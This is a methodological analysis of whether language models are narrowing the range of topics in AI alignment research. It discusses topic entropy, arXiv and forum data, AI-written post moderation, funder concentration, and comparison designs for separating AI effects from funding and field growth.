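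How safety research is defined can change the record more than any trend. ETO's *AI safety*, a page of statistics from a Georgetown University project, counts 11,829 articles with an American author between 2019 and 2024. That is 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. The conference dataset has 585 safety papers for the same years. ETO covers more venues, which explains part of the difference, but its definition, given in *How we define AI safety*, also includes any research on making AI systems work as intended with few side effects.

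Narrower definitions can shift too. The *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, an earlier hand-built list, was meant to cover work motivated by the safety of transformative AI. Its compilers added some borderline papers after a reader suggested them, and one compiler expected the next year's review to remove them. An analyst should apply one definition to all the years at once, since a looser definition in later years would make the field appear to broaden.

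### Topic entropy in the conference papers

The table shows the six largest topics in the conference dataset. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight is the supervision of models on tasks that people cannot easily check.

| Topic | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 12.8% |
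| Red-teaming | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
| Eleven other topics | 267 | 11.5% |

With all 17 topics counted separately, H is 2.08, or 8.0 effective topics. The HHI is 0.164. Its inverse, 6.1, is the number of equally sized topics that would give the same HHI. This is lower than 8.0 because interpretability and alignment training together make up nearly half the papers.

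The annual review's 74 agendas have a very different entropy, 4.03, or 56 effective topics, because the list is finer and the reviewers tried to include early-stage work. Other lists would give other figures. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt (2025)* (2025), by a postdoctoral researcher, describes itself as a rough attempt that probably favours the areas the researcher knows best.

The 8.0 is a pooled figure for all years, so it cannot show a trend. It mostly describes recent work, since three-quarters of the papers date from 2025 and 2026. The compilers report that adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, that interpretability overtook it in 2023, and that evaluations of dangerous capabilities, work on scheming and deception, and monitoring grew from almost nothing. The number of active topics therefore seems to have risen, but papers may not have become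 more evenly distributed over them. The compilers have released their data, so anyone could calculate the entropy for each year.

Those yearly figures would need correcting for growth in the number of papers. Under the formula for small-sample bias, measured entropy across 17 topics is about 0.08 too low with 101 papers and 0.01 too low with 999. Growth from 2023 to 2026 would therefore raise measured entropy by about 0.07 even if the topics' true shares stayed the same. That equals a 7% rise in the effective number of topics and could hide a real narrowing of the same size.

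Random variation is a bigger problem. The variance of the measured entropy is roughly

Var(H) ≈ [Σ p (ln p)² − H²] / N

With the pooled shares, the standard deviation of the entropy estimate is about 0.09 for 101 papers and 0.03 for 999. The true entropy would have to drop by about 0.27 between 2023 and 2026, reducing the effective number from 8.0 to 6.1, to give an 80% chance of detection. A drop of 0.12 would be enough between 2025 and 2026, but many authors were already using chatbots by 2025, and the years with the least AI influence have the fewest papers.

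If a fifth of the papers moved into the three largest topics, in proportion to those topics' current sizes, entropy would fall by 0.12 and the effective number of topics would drop to 7.1. A comparison of 2023 with 2026 would probably not detect this change. Without a correction, growth would also cancel more than half of the fall in entropy.

The 17-topic list cannot detect convergence within a topic. The annual review divides interpretability and related work into 14 agendas, which are as diverse as about 11 equally used ones. If everyone in interpretability switched to sparse coding, entropy on a list that split the topic in these proportions would fall by 0.68 (the topic's share, 0.28, times the entropy across its agendas, 2.40), and the effective number of topics would drop by almost half.

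### Yearly counts from arXiv

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field based on funding records, events and arXiv searches, provides the closest thing to a published yearly series. One search counted each safety paper once. Separate searches counted papers on individual subjects, including interpretability and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The last two columns of the table show these subject counts divided by the number of safety papers.

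| Year | Safety papers | Interpretability papers per 100 safety papers | RLHF papers per 100 safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | 20 | 7 |
| 2022 | 427 | 19 | 10 |
| 2023 | 890 | 14 | 31 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 12 | 46 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 17 | 47 |

The RLHF search also found papers that the safety search did not, so the last column is not a share of safety papers and does not show that the field converged dramatically on RLHF. *A genealogy of AI safety* explains that RLHF became the standard way to finish training commercial models, so many of the RLHF papers are ordinary machine learning. In the conference dataset, where a model judged each paper individually, alignment training accounts for only 20% of safety papers.

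When a method becomes standard practice, as RLHF has, people may stop calling it safety research. Its papers then drop out of any record built from a list of safety topics, and the field seems to lose a topic that is thriving. Keyword searches can also misdate a topic. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, was central to the field's early years, but the term hardly appears on arXiv before 2024, so a search would date the subject about a decade too late.

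### Changes in where and by whom work is published

Alignment researchers may publish the same work on a forum, arXiv, a company's website or all three. Kirchner and colleagues found that theoretical work tended to appear on the Alignment Forum and applied work on arXiv. A change in the mix of venues can therefore look like a change in topics. For example, if 80% of posts are theoretical and 80% of papers are applied, equal numbers of posts and papers give an even split between the two kinds of work, or 2.0 effective topics. If papers grow to four times the number of posts, theory's share falls to 32% and the effective number to 1.87, although neither venue's mix has changed. An analyst should calculate the trend for each venue separately before combining them.

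Conferences also select what they publish. AI control, which aims to keep a model from doing harm even if it is trying to, accounts for 9 of the 2,328 conference papers (0.4%) but 22 of the 772 outputs under the annual review's agendas (2.8%). The two sources classify papers differently, but a sevenfold gap suggests that much control research appears outside the main conferences. An analyst who followed only the conferences could miss its growth, or could think the field had just discovered the subject when conferences later began accepting papers on it. Examining ICLR's rejected submissions is one way to check for such selection.

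Moderators and members of the Alignment Forum choose which LessWrong posts to promote to it, so its topics partly reflect their judgement of what is relevant. A few prolific authors can also strongly influence the mix of topics. In Kirchner and colleagues' alignment foundations group, the five most productive authors wrote up to 444 of the 988 articles. If two or three of them stop posting, the forum's topic shares can change substantially for reasons unrelated to language models. Counting each author equally when reporting the trend would reveal this.

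Newcomers create a composition effect at the conferences. The compilers of the conference dataset searched the full texts for safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found a link to at least one in about 600 papers. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 that the compilers could retrieve for 2026. Open Philanthropy, the field's main philanthropic funder, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. These counts are minimums because the search used a fixed list of names and missed an estimated 10% of affiliations.

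Most recent growth has come from people outside the established safety organisations, so convergence within those organisations would barely affect the field's average. If their members write 16% of the papers, a 20% fall in the mean distance between those papers would lower the field's mean distance by only 0.5%. An analyst should therefore also measure the dispersion of these organisations' papers separately.

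### Embeddings, references and links

Embeddings require only text, so they work for both forum posts and papers, but they don't allow a direct comparison between the two. In Kirchner and colleagues' map, forum posts and arXiv papers tended to occupy different regions. Some of this distance reflects different subjects, and some probably reflects the difference between informal posts and scientific abstracts. An analyst can still track the spread of forum posts over time if they use the same part of each post, such as its title and first 200 words.

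Cross-posting distorts measures of semantic novelty. If a team publishes a paper and then summarises it on the forum, the post's nearest earlier neighbour is the team's own paper, so the post's novelty score is close to zero. The analyst should group all versions of a work and keep only the earliest. Extracting the question, method and main finding from each text would help match the versions and make posts easier to compare with papers.

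The measure of atypical combinations needs the most adaptation. It usually replaces each reference with its journal, but forum posts have no journals, and alignment papers cite many preprints. Treating arXiv as a single journal would put references on game theory and neural networks in the same category. An analyst could instead assign each cited work to a topic and look for rare pairs of topics. This would require a fixed topic list and a baseline from before ChatGPT.

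The disruption index is the least suitable measure. Its usual citation window is still open for work since 2023, and citations of alignment work are often incomplete or split between versions. A former member of Anthropic's interpretability team pointed out that the arXiv versions of some of the team's papers have almost no citations, because readers cite the versions on the team's website. With so few recorded citations, the score would depend on which version an author cited.

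For simpler measures, links in posts can replace citations. LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism community, list the later posts and comments that link to a post, with dates. An analyst could calculate the effective number of works that a year's posts link to, and should exclude links to an author's own posts, Wikipedia and forum rules. A fall in this number would not show that authors were asking fewer questions, since posts on very different subjects can link to the same introduction.

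### AI-written posts and moderation

Neither LessWrong nor the EA Forum seems to have published the share of its posts that AI wrote. When LessWrong adopted its first policy on AI writing in 2025, it reported a growing number of posts and comments that looked wholly or partly AI-written. The policy barred first-time writers from using AI text and allowed established users to do so if they added significant value. A commenter on the policy, evidently a moderator, wrote that many new submissions were AI-generated and that they had become much harder to recognise in the previous month or two.

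LessWrong tightened its policy on AI-written text in March 2026. Text that a model has written or substantially edited must now go into labelled blocks. The site also lowered the AI-detector score above which it automatically rejects posts, and extended this rule to established users. Posts from before and after the change were therefore selected differently. A change in style at that point may come from moderation, and so may a change in topics if AI-written posts cluster around particular subjects.

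Under LessWrong's rules, text written by a person does not count as AI output, even when a model helped find the facts or develop the arguments. A post can therefore take its central idea from a chatbot without needing a label.

The detector also misses some AI-assisted writing. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told LessWrong's moderators that a model had helped substantially with four of his popular posts. All four scored 0.0. He usually dictates a draft, has Gemini turn the recording into prose in his own style, and edits the result. The score may be reasonable for this kind of use, because the ideas were his from the start, but an analyst cannot assume that low-scoring authors don't use AI.

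Since July 2026, the EA Forum (2026) has scanned every new post with Pangram, a commercial detector. Instead of automatically rejecting posts that score high enough, it labels them as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written. The labels replaced a rule that required authors to disclose AI writing. Under that rule, some people disclosed uses that didn't need disclosure, while others claimed to have edited substantially when they had made little effort. The moderators set the label thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled. They also move low-quality posts off the front page, and in their experience nearly all fully AI-written posts are low-quality.

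*Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, written by a daily reader, describes a list of 15 to 20 posts a day, mostly by brand-new users. The writer believes that most of the long posts by new users with no upvotes are entirely AI-generated. This is the impression of someone who wants stricter rules, and it covers all subjects on the forum, not only AI safety, but it suggests that the number of posts is no longer a good measure of how much research people are doing.

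Different moderation can produce different trends from the same submissions. Suppose a forum receives 100 posts spread evenly over ten topics and 50 AI-written posts on an eleventh, machine consciousness. It would have 8.8 effective topics if it accepted everything and 10 if it rejected all the AI-written posts. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* makes rejected submissions public, so an analyst could measure the effect of moderation by calculating the trend with and without them. An analyst interested in researchers could count only posts by authors who had posted before 2023, although this would leave out genuine newcomers.

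### Models in alignment researchers' own work

There seems to be no survey of how alignment researchers use language models, so the evidence consists of individual accounts. The most relevant comes from a participant in a day of grant writing on AI safety. The lead author opened with ten ideas from ChatGPT, the planned brainstorming never happened, and the final document was almost identical to the model's first answer. The project won funding. The participant thought the ideas were about six years out of date and that research proposals were increasingly returning to transparency, accountability, fairness and accuracy.

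This account comes from one person, who opposes using AI for research writing and brainstorming. But it describes how a shared model could narrow a field, and if such cases are common, they should appear in the publication record. The conference dataset would be the wrong place to look for them, because it classes explainability and fairness separately from AI safety. If models were steering safety researchers towards those subjects, the safety papers would show little sign of it. An analyst should follow researchers who have published safety papers and include their later work, even when the classifier no longer counts it as safety.

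Other accounts suggest that AI also influences what people read and what they decide not to publish. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes using its database to find relevant papers when planning a project, then having an AI read and summarise the best matches. *The Guardrail*, a website that collects new safety papers from arXiv every day, filters them with a language model and offers a weekly top ten by significance and novelty. Such tools could broaden what people read by drawing attention to obscure papers, or narrow it by recommending the same ten papers to everyone.

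In the discussion of LessWrong's 2025 policy, one user described asking a model how a mainstream alignment researcher might respond to a draft. The draft improved, but the user had not published it. Another user estimated Claude's contribution to their thinking at 40 to 50%. If models discourage unusual posts more often than ordinary ones, the range of posts on the forum will narrow even if none of them are AI-written. Researchers would need drafts or interviews to detect this, because unpublished posts leave no public record.

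### The smallest narrowing a test could find

The number of available papers limits what even a careful comparison could detect. For two years with n₁ and n₂ papers, the smallest fall in mean pairwise distance that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is about

5.6σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

As in the earlier power calculation, σ is 5% of the mean distance. The last two columns of the table show what share of the later year's papers would have to be AI-led to cause such a fall, assuming none of the earlier year's papers were. Daa is again the mean distance between two AI-led papers, and all other pairs have a mean distance of 1.

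| Comparison | Smallest detectable fall | AI-led share needed if Daa = 0.8 | AI-led share needed if Daa = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2023 and 2026 | 2.9% | 38% | 76% |
| Forum posts, 400 in each year | 2.0% | 31% | 63% |
| arXiv papers, 2023 and 2025 | 1.0% | 23% | 46% |

Convergence would be easiest to detect in the arXiv papers. A strong effect could be detectable there if about a quarter of papers took their direction from a model. If the effect is as small as in most of the brainstorming experiments, nearly half the papers would have to do so, and convergence in the conference papers would probably be undetectable even at 70%. Ordinary changes in research topics, which have been large in alignment, would raise these thresholds.

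Information about who used a model would allow a more sensitive test. Mohapatra and Pruthi's collection of AI-use statements covers ICLR 2026, which is also in the conference dataset, so an analyst could match the statements to the papers and compare safety papers that declare different uses. The result would be weak evidence, because few authors say where their ideas came from.

A survey could ask alignment researchers directly how they use language models. *LLMs as Research Tools* (2024) asked published researchers from many fields about several uses, and treated editing and developing ideas as separate categories. A survey could reach much of the alignment field because it is small. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical safety research at the equivalent of 620 full-time researchers. If respondents agreed to have their answers linked to their publications, an analyst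 could check whether the work of those who get ideas from models is less varied than the work of those who use them only for editing.

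## Separating the effect of AI from funding, hiring and field growth

If alignment research has narrowed since 2022, shared advice from language models is only one possible cause. In the same years the field gained a great deal of money, most of it from one funder, along with new government institutes, new employers and many newcomers. It also began studying mainly language models. An analyst has to work out how each of these changes would affect the publication record before attributing a narrowing to advice from language models.

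### Who pays for alignment research

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 philanthropic funders, what they gave to AI safety in 2025, and what they expect to give in 2026. The largest by far is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. The funding concentration in the table is calculated from these figures.

| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Total from listed funders | $566 million | $1,852 million |
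| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 54% |
| HHI across funders | 0.54 | 0.33 |

Funding therefore seems to be growing quickly and becoming less concentrated. But some of the 2026 figures are only targets, and some money appears twice because one funder gives through another. The funders are also less independent than the HHI implies. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's two main donors, is funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round.

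Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and training people for the field. In 2026, a single grant of $160 million for a new alignment organisation, Resolution, was nearly as large as the 2024 total. If Resolution's researchers concentrate on a few problems, the grant alone could noticeably change the field's topic shares.

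A dominant funder narrows a field only if it supports a narrow range of work, and the evidence on this is mixed. An analysis of Open Philanthropy's recorded grants for technical safety in 2024 found that 68% of the $28 million went to evaluations and benchmarks. The analysis is quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, a page on which a language model checks claims against their sources. But Longterm Wiki also reports that the funder's 2025 call for technical proposals offered about $40 million across 21 research areas. The HHI across funders measures only how concentrated funding is among them, so an analyst also needs the topic of each grant.

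Governments became major funders from 2023. The funding history behind the yearly arXiv counts of safety papers lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026 and 79 grants worth $764 million. Governments account for about $339 million of this, including $159 million from the UK's AI Security Institute. The history's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 is doubtful, because several government entries are budgets for four or five years and the figures for Coefficient Giving are only partial. Coefficient Giving reports committing $519 million in 2024 and 2025 alone, although its categories are not identical to the history's.

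Grants also only partly explain which topics researchers study. Interpretability received only about $1 million of the itemised grants, yet the number of interpretability papers on arXiv rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. Much of the money for this work came from employers and investors. For example, Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised $50 million in a single round.

### Employers, newcomers and field size

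Of the 620 full-time equivalents in the 2025 headcount of technical safety research, 122 are in interpretability. Anthropic and Goodfire employ 69 of the 122, so their hiring plans could have a large effect on this part of the field. Across all topics, however, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta employ only 90 of the 620.

The headcount is rough, and is more useful for identifying large employers than for measuring topic shares. Its compiler found organisations with a search engine and an AI research tool, estimated staff numbers from their websites, and gave each organisation a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's researchers therefore count as working on interpretability. Apart Research appears twice, and a university researcher commented that the list omits many academics who work on safety without belonging to a safety organisation.

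New organisations do not necessarily bring new topics. The funding history lists 24 organisations founded in 2024, 6 of which work on interpretability, and 7 founded in 2025, though it covers recent years in more detail than earlier ones. Many of these organisations have one to five employees, so counting organisations would also exaggerate how widely the research is spread.

Training programmes and career grants influence who enters the field. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, all but 27 of them that year, according to Manifund. People who take the same courses or have the same mentors may start on similar topics even if they don't use AI. An analyst could check this by measuring how varied each entering cohort's first papers are. If first papers have become less varied from one cohort to the next while established researchers'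 papers are as varied as before, training is a more likely cause than a model that everyone uses.

The number of known technical researchers roughly doubled between the 2022 and 2025 headcounts, while safety papers on arXiv increased ninefold. Most of the additional papers must come from people outside the listed organisations, higher output per person, or authors applying the safety label more widely. Each of these can change topic shares even if established researchers keep working on the same questions.

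Growth may also change how people use the literature. Chu and Evans argue in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021) that when too many papers appear, readers lack the time to understand unfamiliar ideas and fall back on well-known works. They found that in large fields, citations go disproportionately to papers already well cited, and the list of the most-cited papers changes little.

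Chu and Evans estimate in their supplement that when a field publishes ten times as many papers a year, the correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's rises by 0.09, about as much as it does over 15 years in a field of constant size. They also followed the same authors over time in electrical and electronic engineering. When the number of papers grew tenfold, each citation these authors made was about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 1% of papers. Growth therefore affects established researchers as well as newcomers.

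Safety papers on arXiv increased almost elevenfold from 2021 to 2025. If the study's estimates apply to alignment, which is much smaller and younger than most of the fields it covered, growth alone could produce effects of about this size. These effects are on citations, not topics. Growth could therefore lower the pooled effective number of cited works even if nobody asked a chatbot for references.

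### Language models as the thing studied

A field can converge on language models as a research topic even if its researchers take no advice from them. In the funding history, work on foundations and strategy falls from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rises to about 60%. The early figure comes from only nine events, and all the shares depend on which events the compiler found. But the direction is plausible, and the turn towards working with existing large models dates to 2020–2021 in this history, before ChatGPT was released.

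A shift toward studying chatbots could look like AI-induced convergence in several indicators. Papers that examine the same chatbots share vocabulary, cite the same technical reports and lie closer together in embedding space. The shift could also speed up after 2022 because chatbots became more capable and more widely used, which gave researchers good reasons to study them.

Giving each paper separate labels for its research question and the system studied would help. Papers on deception in language models and papers on deception in game-playing programs address the same question in different systems. If the range of systems shrinks while the range of questions stays the same, researchers have changed what they experiment on but may not have abandoned any questions. If the range of questions narrows even among papers on language models, the shift to studying language models cannot fully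 explain the narrowing.

### How the mix of authors changes entropy

Suppose company researchers split their papers 70/20/10 across three topics and independent researchers split theirs 20/30/50. When companies write 30% of the papers, the field's shares are 35/27/38, or 2.97 effective topics. When companies write 90%, the shares are 65/21/14, or 2.42 effective topics. The field has narrowed by almost a fifth, although nobody has changed topic. This composition effect is a realistic concern because company papers in AI research were already less diverse than others before ChatGPT.

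An analyst can divide the total entropy into two parts:

H = Σ w_g H_g + B

Here w_g is the share of papers written by group g, and H_g is the entropy of that group's papers. B, the part that comes from differences between the groups, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence with each group weighted by w_g. It is zero when all groups have the same mix of topics. The table compares the starting point with three possible changes.

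| Situation | Average entropy within groups | Between-group part B | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies write 30% of papers | 0.96 | 0.13 | 2.97 |
| Companies write 90%, nobody changes topic | 0.82 | 0.06 | 2.42 |
| All researchers move a fifth of their papers to the first topic | 0.96 | 0.08 | 2.84 |
| Only companies concentrate, to 90/5/5 | 0.84 | 0.23 | 2.91 |

When companies grow, both parts of the entropy fall, even though the entropy of each group's own work stays constant. Splitting the entropy therefore does not remove a composition effect by itself. The analyst also has to hold the groups' shares at their earlier level, here 30%, which keeps the effective number of topics at 2.97.

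With the groups' shares fixed, B helps distinguish between other causes. If a funder or employer directs only its own people to a topic they already concentrate on, their work becomes less like everyone else's and B rises. If all researchers receive the same advice, their work becomes more alike and B falls. In the example, the shared advice narrows the companies' work but broadens that of the independents, who had done little on the first topic. Average entropy within groups therefore hardly changes, so comparing each group's breadth could miss this convergence, but B falls by more than a third.

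In general, if every group moves the same proportion of its papers to the same mix of topics, B falls by at least that proportion. But a fall in B shows only that the groups share some influence, which may not be chatbots. B would also fall if language models became the main thing studied, if every group applied to the same funder, or if growth in the field made everyone rely on the same few papers.

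Small samples create another false signal. With G groups, K topics and N papers, B comes out too high by about

(G − 1)(K − 1) / (2N)

With two groups and the 17 topics of the conference dataset, growth from 2023 to 2026 would by itself lower the measured B by about 0.07, which would look the same as the effect of shared advice. Taking equal samples from each group every year avoids most of this problem.

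### Following the same authors

An analyst can remove the effect of people joining or leaving the field by following the same group of authors from before 2023. The results would favour AI as the explanation if authors with different employers and funders moved towards one another's topics after they started asking models for ideas, while authors who used models only for editing moved less.

A change of job could produce the same pattern. Someone who joins an AI company may switch to its research agenda and start using its chatbot in the same month. Following only people who kept their employer and funder would help, but those people probably have more settled topics than most. It also wouldn't rule out field growth, which Chu and Evans found changes the citations of established authors too.

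### Comparing people with different funders

If one funder's priorities are causing the narrowing, it should be strongest among that funder's grantees and follow changes in its programmes. If chatbots are the cause, researchers with other funders or no grant should converge too. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of AI safety grants compiled from public sources, could help link many researchers to their funders, but it is incomplete. For one fund with an estimated $47 million in grants, individual records cover only 9% of the money.

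Many organisations have several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five backers of the safety research group, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An analyst cannot assign such a group's papers to a single funder, but could estimate each funder's share of its budget.

Funding could still cause narrowing among researchers with different funders if those funders follow one another or share donors. Topic choice can also affect funding, since a funder may choose people because they already work on a popular topic. If researchers moved to a topic before receiving a grant, the grant is unlikely to have caused the move, unless they were preparing an application for it.

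### Restrictions on access to chatbots

A chatbot ban provides an imperfect comparison group because people find ways around it. Italy blocked ChatGPT from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found a sizeable but short-lived drop in Italian users' output and an increase in people using Tor, software that can bypass website blocks. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity and warns that such workarounds reduce the measured effect.

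A four-week ban is also a poor test of effects on research topics, because few researchers choose a new project in any given month. Longer restrictions have not kept scientists from using ChatGPT. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, estimated that authors had used it in about 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, with use 7.7% higher in countries where OpenAI did not offer it. Most of the preprints from those countries came from China. Greater demand for help with English does not seem to explain the whole gap, because use was also higher in restricted countries when Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. An analyst who treated the restricted countries as unexposed would have mistaken the group that used ChatGPT more for the control group.

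When an AI tool is built into the platform where people publish, it can be useful to compare people who have access to it with people who do not. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared countries where a petition site offered an AI writing tool with countries where it did not. After the tool's introduction, the mean similarity between petitions rose by 0.056 from an average of 0.240, so the distance between them (one minus similarity) fell by about 7%. Part of this change may be shared wording, since the tool helped people write the text, but the study shows that comparing by access can detect convergence.

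Universities or training programmes could introduce an AI tool at different times. If each group's projects became more alike after its own starting date, with a delay long enough for new work to appear, AI would be the more likely cause. But institutions that introduce tools early may also have more money or closer links to AI companies. Assigning the starting dates by lottery would solve this problem, and a fellowship programme could do so with applicants who have not yet chosen a project.

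### Comparison fields and false start dates

When a whole field is exposed to AI, an analyst can build a comparison from other fields. The method, called synthetic control, weights these fields so that their combined trend matches the target field's as closely as possible up to a chosen date. The gap between the two trends after that date is the estimated effect of AI. For alignment research, the comparison fields might be robotics, computer security and other parts of machine learning, and the outcome might be the effective number of topics relative to its level before 2023.

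Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, applied this method to the number of mathematics papers listed on arXiv. They matched mathematics to a weighted combination of 18 other subject archives using data from 2018 to 2025. From January to August 2026, mathematics had 47,127 listings, 11.9% more than the combination's 42,113. The gap stayed between 11.3% and 13.4% when they left out important comparison archives one at a time.

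The weighted comparison also seems to work better than extending a field's own trend. When Nee and colleagues extended the pre-ChatGPT trend in mathematics, the estimated excess for 2026 was 36.8% with a trend starting in 2018 and 62.1% with one starting in 2020, because a small difference in slope becomes large after several years. The results also depend on the choice of comparison fields. With six archives outside physics, the estimates ranged from −3.4% to 11.3%, though these archives had matched mathematics poorly in the earlier years.

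A separate check repeated the analysis for each archive other than mathematics, as if that archive were the one affected. Among the 15 archives that could be matched well enough, mathematics had the largest break relative to its earlier fit. It would rank first by chance one time in 15, or 6.7%, so no result could have reached the usual 5% level. An alignment study would need at least 20 fields, including alignment itself, for a result to be able to reach that level.

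A gap opening between alignment and the comparison fields would favour AI as the explanation only if alignment researchers rely on models for ideas more than other researchers do. The effect of a change specific to alignment, such as the 2026 jump in funding, would look the same. The absence of a gap would not rule out an effect of AI, because researchers in the comparison fields also use chatbots. Nee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit, saying that they can identify the unusual growth in mathematics but not how much of it AI caused.

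Rerunning an analysis with false start dates shows how often the method finds an effect where none should exist. Nee and colleagues repeated their analysis for the same eight months of three earlier years and found gaps of 1.1% in 2023, 1.9% in 2024 and −6.6% in 2025. The 2026 gap is clearly larger, but the 2025 gap shows that ordinary variation is not small. A study of ChatGPT's effect on alignment topics should use false dates before its release, such as 2019, 2020 and 2021. An effect of AI advice should appear only after the real date. A similar break in 2020 would suggest that topics had already started to narrow because the field was turning to language models as a subject.

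Repeating the test at false dates cannot separate the effects of events that happened at the same time. The FTX Future Fund, which had given at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022, collapsed in November of that year, the same month OpenAI released ChatGPT. Any break at that date could reflect the loss of a funder. An analyst could repeat the test without the fund's grantees, though other researchers may also have changed their plans when it collapsed.

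### Topics that funders request and topics that models suggest

Funders publish dated descriptions of the work they want. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) lists initiatives in its call for founders of new AI safety organisations. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for research on open-weight models and groups its suggestions under making such models safer to release, understanding alignment failures, and measuring and forecasting risk. Both calls are too recent to explain most papers from 2026, but earlier calls could provide lists of the work funders wanted in earlier years.

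The analyst would then ask models from the same period for alignment research ideas, using prompts that describe real researchers' backgrounds, and sort the answers into the same topics. Topics common in both the models' answers and the funders' lists cannot separate the effect of AI from that of funding, so the most informative topics are those common in only one. If topics common only in the models' answers grow fastest, this favours AI as the explanation. If growth follows the funders' lists regardless of the models' answers, funding is the better explanation.

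Models are trained on the field's writing, however, so when papers match a model's suggestions, the influence may have run in either direction. A model might suggest sparse coding because many researchers had already adopted it, and the topic might continue to grow without the model's influence. Models may also have been trained on earlier funding calls, and funders may have used models to write new ones.

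Papers from the months between the end of a model's training data and its release can help show whether the model influenced the field or only predicted it. The model was not trained on these papers and could not have influenced them, so their agreement with its suggestions shows how well it predicts where the field was going anyway. If 30% of papers in this period match the topics the model suggests most often, and 31% do so two years after its release, there is little sign of influence. A rise to 40%, concentrated among people who use models for ideas, would be much better evidence of influence.

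Older models would complicate this check because they may already have led researchers to the same topics. The models released soon after ChatGPT are the most useful, since few researchers had consulted a chatbot before then. The check only works with the original versions, because a current model was trained on the later papers and would appear to have predicted them.

### When funders and colleagues also use models

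Controlling for funding can remove part of AI's effect. Suppose AI lowers a field's dispersion by 5%, with 3 points because researchers take ideas from models and 2 points because models lead grantmakers to favour similar projects. Comparing researchers with the same funding would show an effect of about 3%, which is a valid estimate of AI's influence outside funding but understates its total effect.

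Some evidence suggests that grantmakers consult models. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) collected comments from about five people with relevant knowledge, one of whom cited Claude's estimate of the chance that leading AI companies lose most of their value. This shows how one model's judgement could reach several funders, though citing an estimate is far from letting a model choose projects. Hiring managers could use models similarly when they describe a role or compare candidates' research proposals.

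Applicants' use of models may also affect who gets funded. Qian and colleagues found that it was associated with a higher success rate at the NIH. In alignment, using models may instead lower the chance of funding, because Project Tailwind automatically filters out submissions that appear AI-generated. The funded projects could then look more varied than the applications did.

Analysts should report the total difference first and then the difference with funding held constant, without treating the second number as a correction of the first. Manifund posts project proposals publicly before they are funded, so an analyst could see where the narrowing happens by comparing what people proposed with what donors supported. If the proposals are already converging, donors' choices cannot fully explain the narrowing.

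Funding and AI use also grow together for reasons unrelated to research topics. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) links the next increase in safety funding to stock-market listings by AI companies. Chen suspects that several existing funders also have much of their wealth in AI. When models improve, more researchers use them and funders may have more to give, so the two influences are hard to separate in yearly data.

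Non-users make a poor control group because AI's effects spill over to them from users, so comparing different uses is more promising. One could compare people who ask models for ideas with people who ask only for editing. One could also compare researchers who are choosing a new project with those partway through a multi-year grant, who can consult the same chatbots but have less freedom to change direction. If the range of topics narrows equally in both groups, suggestions from models are unlikely to be the main cause. But flexible grants would weaken this contrast, and a new funding call could produce the same difference between the groups by mainly affecting researchers who are free to change direction.

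### A test plan

The basic data should be arXiv safety papers and Alignment Forum posts from 2018 to 2026, selected using one definition throughout. For each work, the analyst should record the question, the system studied, the main finding, the authors' employers at the time and the year each author entered the field. The analyst can identify funders from Trace and the papers' acknowledgements. The analyst should also survey authors and link their answers to their publications, to establish when they began using models and whether they use them for ideas or only for editing.

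To account for field growth, the analyst can estimate how much concentration to expect in alignment from its size alone. This estimate can use the yearly data Chu and Evans have released on each subject's number of papers, citation inequality and changes in the most-cited list. The table lists the comparisons and the results that would count against an AI effect.

| Comparison | Result that would count against an AI effect |
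|---|---|
| Effective number of questions, with the shares of employers and entry cohorts held at their 2022 levels | The narrowing disappears |
| The same trend with false start dates in 2019, 2020 and 2021 | A false date gives as large a break as the real one |
| Authors who get ideas from models and authors who use them only for editing, matched on employer, funder and topics before 2023 | The two groups' dispersion changes equally |
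| Topics that models suggest but funders do not request | Papers match them no more often after a model's release than just before it |
| Researchers grouped by main funder | Only one funder's grantees narrow |
| Concentration of citations compared with that in other fields of similar size | Alignment is no more concentrated than its size predicts |

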